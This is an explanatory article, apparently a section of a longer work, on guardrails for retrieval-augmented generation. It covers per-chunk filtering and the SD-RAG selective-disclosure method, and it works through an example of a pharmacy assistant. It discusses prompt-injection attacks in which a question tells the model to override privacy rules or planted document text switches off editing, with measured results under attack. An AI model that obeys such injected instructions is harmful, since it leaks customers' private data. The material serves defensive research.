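Only 16 of the 118 papers in the review by Liu and colleagues consider an authorised user as the possible attacker, although a subscriber who is allowed to search a licensed collection is well placed to copy it.

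### Checking each retrieved chunk

After the search, the system can send each chunk to a guardrail separately, drop or mask the ones that fail, fetch replacements if too few are left, and build the prompt from the resulting chunks.

Moving a topic filter from the question to the retrieved chunks helps in some cases. A question about the price of medicines might retrieve an election leaflet about drug prices, which a filter on the chunks can detect but a filter on the question can't. Moving the filter doesn't help with the customer's question about the painkiller, because all four retrieved chunks are about medicines, so the filter passes them.

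A content-level check benefits more from running before the model writes, because the forum post hasn't yet been blended with the leaflet. The pharmacy could check every chunk against its written policy to catch the post, and use a detector to mask personal data in the ticket. The handbook page is harder to handle at this stage. The system can easily recognise it, since it records which document each chunk came from, but blocking the page would remove facts that the pharmacy wants to share.

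These checks can fail when related text is split between chunks. If a pharmacist's page quotes the forum's claim at the end of one chunk and corrects it at the start of the next, the check may block the quotation and pass the correction, which no longer makes sense alone. A ticket split between two chunks may also pass, even though the model receives both halves.

False alarms add up across chunks as they do across sentences. If a check wrongly blocks 5% of good chunks, independently of one another, a search that returns four good chunks loses at least one in about 19% of cases. Misses add up too. If the check misses 20% of unsafe posts and the search returns three, at least one gets through in $1-0.8^3$, or about 49%, of cases. The true figure would probably be lower, because a check that catches one post is likely to catch similar ones.

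An operator can save time by checking each chunk once, at indexing, and storing the verdict as a label. The search can then exclude the forum post the same way it excludes the ticket, without delaying the customer. But the pharmacy would have to rerun the check whenever it changed its policy, and a stored verdict can't reflect the other chunks that end up in the same prompt.

Removing chunks usually makes answers worse. Xu and colleagues observe that access-control and privacy defences commonly reduce usefulness, speed or retrieval quality. The loss depends on how precisely the control selects what to remove. Failing closed on missing labels lowered the score by about 0.02 in the test above, whereas the distance threshold that Zeng and colleagues tested cut the answer-quality score by two thirds. The two scores aren't on the same scale.

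### Rewriting chunks before the main model receives them

Instead of dropping a chunk, a system can edit it. Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *SD-RAG*, propose a method called selective disclosure, which applies the operator's rules to the retrieved text before the main model answers. It works as follows:

1. The operator writes rules in plain language, such as "hide the names of patients".
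2. At indexing, the software embeds the rules and attaches each one to the chunks most similar to it.
3. When a question arrives, the search retrieves chunks as usual and collects the rules attached to them.
4. The system ranks these rules and keeps the highest-ranked ones.
5. A language model edits the chunks according to the rules. Its prompt contains the chunks and the rules but not the user's question.
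6. The main model answers the question from the edited text.

The central idea is to leave the question out of the fifth step. If one prompt contains both private text and a stranger's question, the question can instruct the model to ignore the rules. Al Masoud and colleagues generalize this into the principle that no prompt should combine unfiltered data with unfiltered user input if its output goes straight to an untrusted person.

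The editing model can either mask sensitive phrases by replacing them with placeholders or rephrase the text to obey the rules while keeping its general meaning.

To test the method, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write short articles containing sensitive details, along with questions that a careful assistant could answer without revealing them. They compared both kinds of editing with a single prompt that contained the rules, the unedited text and the question. The privacy score is the share of relevant rules that an answer follows, and completeness measures how much of the safe information the answer includes. The table shows average results for two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3 8B. In the "attack" columns, the question included an instruction to override the rules.

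| Method | Privacy | Privacy, attack | Completeness | Completeness, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the main prompt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Rephrasing first | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Masking first | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 58%" is a rise of 58 percentage points under attack, from 0.20 to 0.78. For ordinary questions, masking raised the privacy score by about 32 points and lowered completeness by 9.

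With masking, answers still broke about 17% of the relevant rules, even without an attack. The real figure could be higher, because the researchers counted a rule as broken only if particular words from the article appeared in the answer. An answer that described a patient without using those words would count as breaking no rules. Larger models might edit more reliably, but the test didn't include any.

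The software can also miss relevant rules. In a separate test with 120 rules and 639 chunks, it attached each rule to the 50 most similar chunks and then kept only the highest-ranked rules for each question. Keeping more rules recovered more of the relevant ones. This matching relies on similarity of meaning, as a centroid topic filter does, so it could have the same weakness. A ticket that mostly discusses tablets might be matched with the rules about medicines and not the one about customers' names. The pharmacy has only a few rules, so it could avoid the problem by applying all of them to every chunk, though this would make the prompt longer. Either way, editing requires at least one extra model call per question.

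Masking would suit the ticket, where the problem is the name and the illness, but it would help with the handbook page only if it blanked out the publisher's sentences entirely. Rephrasing would suit the handbook page, but it could make the forum post worse by turning "I've taken both for years and feel fine" into "some patients take both without trouble", which sounds more authoritative.

Al Masoud and colleagues point out two further limits. First, someone who already knows a name can put it in the question. If the neighbour asks what Anna Hale phoned about and the assistant replies that a customer phoned about kidney disease, the masking has achieved little, because the search used her name to find the ticket. Masking the ticket before indexing makes this less likely, because the stored text no longer contains her name. Second, the method assumes that nobody has planted instructions in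 the documents that could switch off the editing. That is reasonable for a store that only trusted staff can change, but not for the pharmacy's forum posts, which members of the public write.

*Highlight & Summarize*, by Cherubin and Paverd (2025), separates questions from documents more strictly. According to Liu and colleagues, the model that writes the answer never receives the user's raw question together with the protected sources. This should make it much harder for a question to instruct the model to copy a source. But the pharmacy's customer gives no such instruction, and the separation doesn't check whether a source's advice is safe.

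A simpler way to edit chunks is to condense them, which leaves the model less text to copy. Al Masoud and colleagues had the search return only summaries of the articles instead of the original chunks. With rephrasing in use, the privacy score rose from 0.74 to 0.81 and completeness fell from 0.64 to 0.53. Summaries tend to lose names, dates and exact wording, so they offer some protection for the ticket and more for the handbook page, but little against the forum post. The customer wants to know whether he can take the two medicines together, so a summariser that picks out what is relevant to his question will keep the post's advice.
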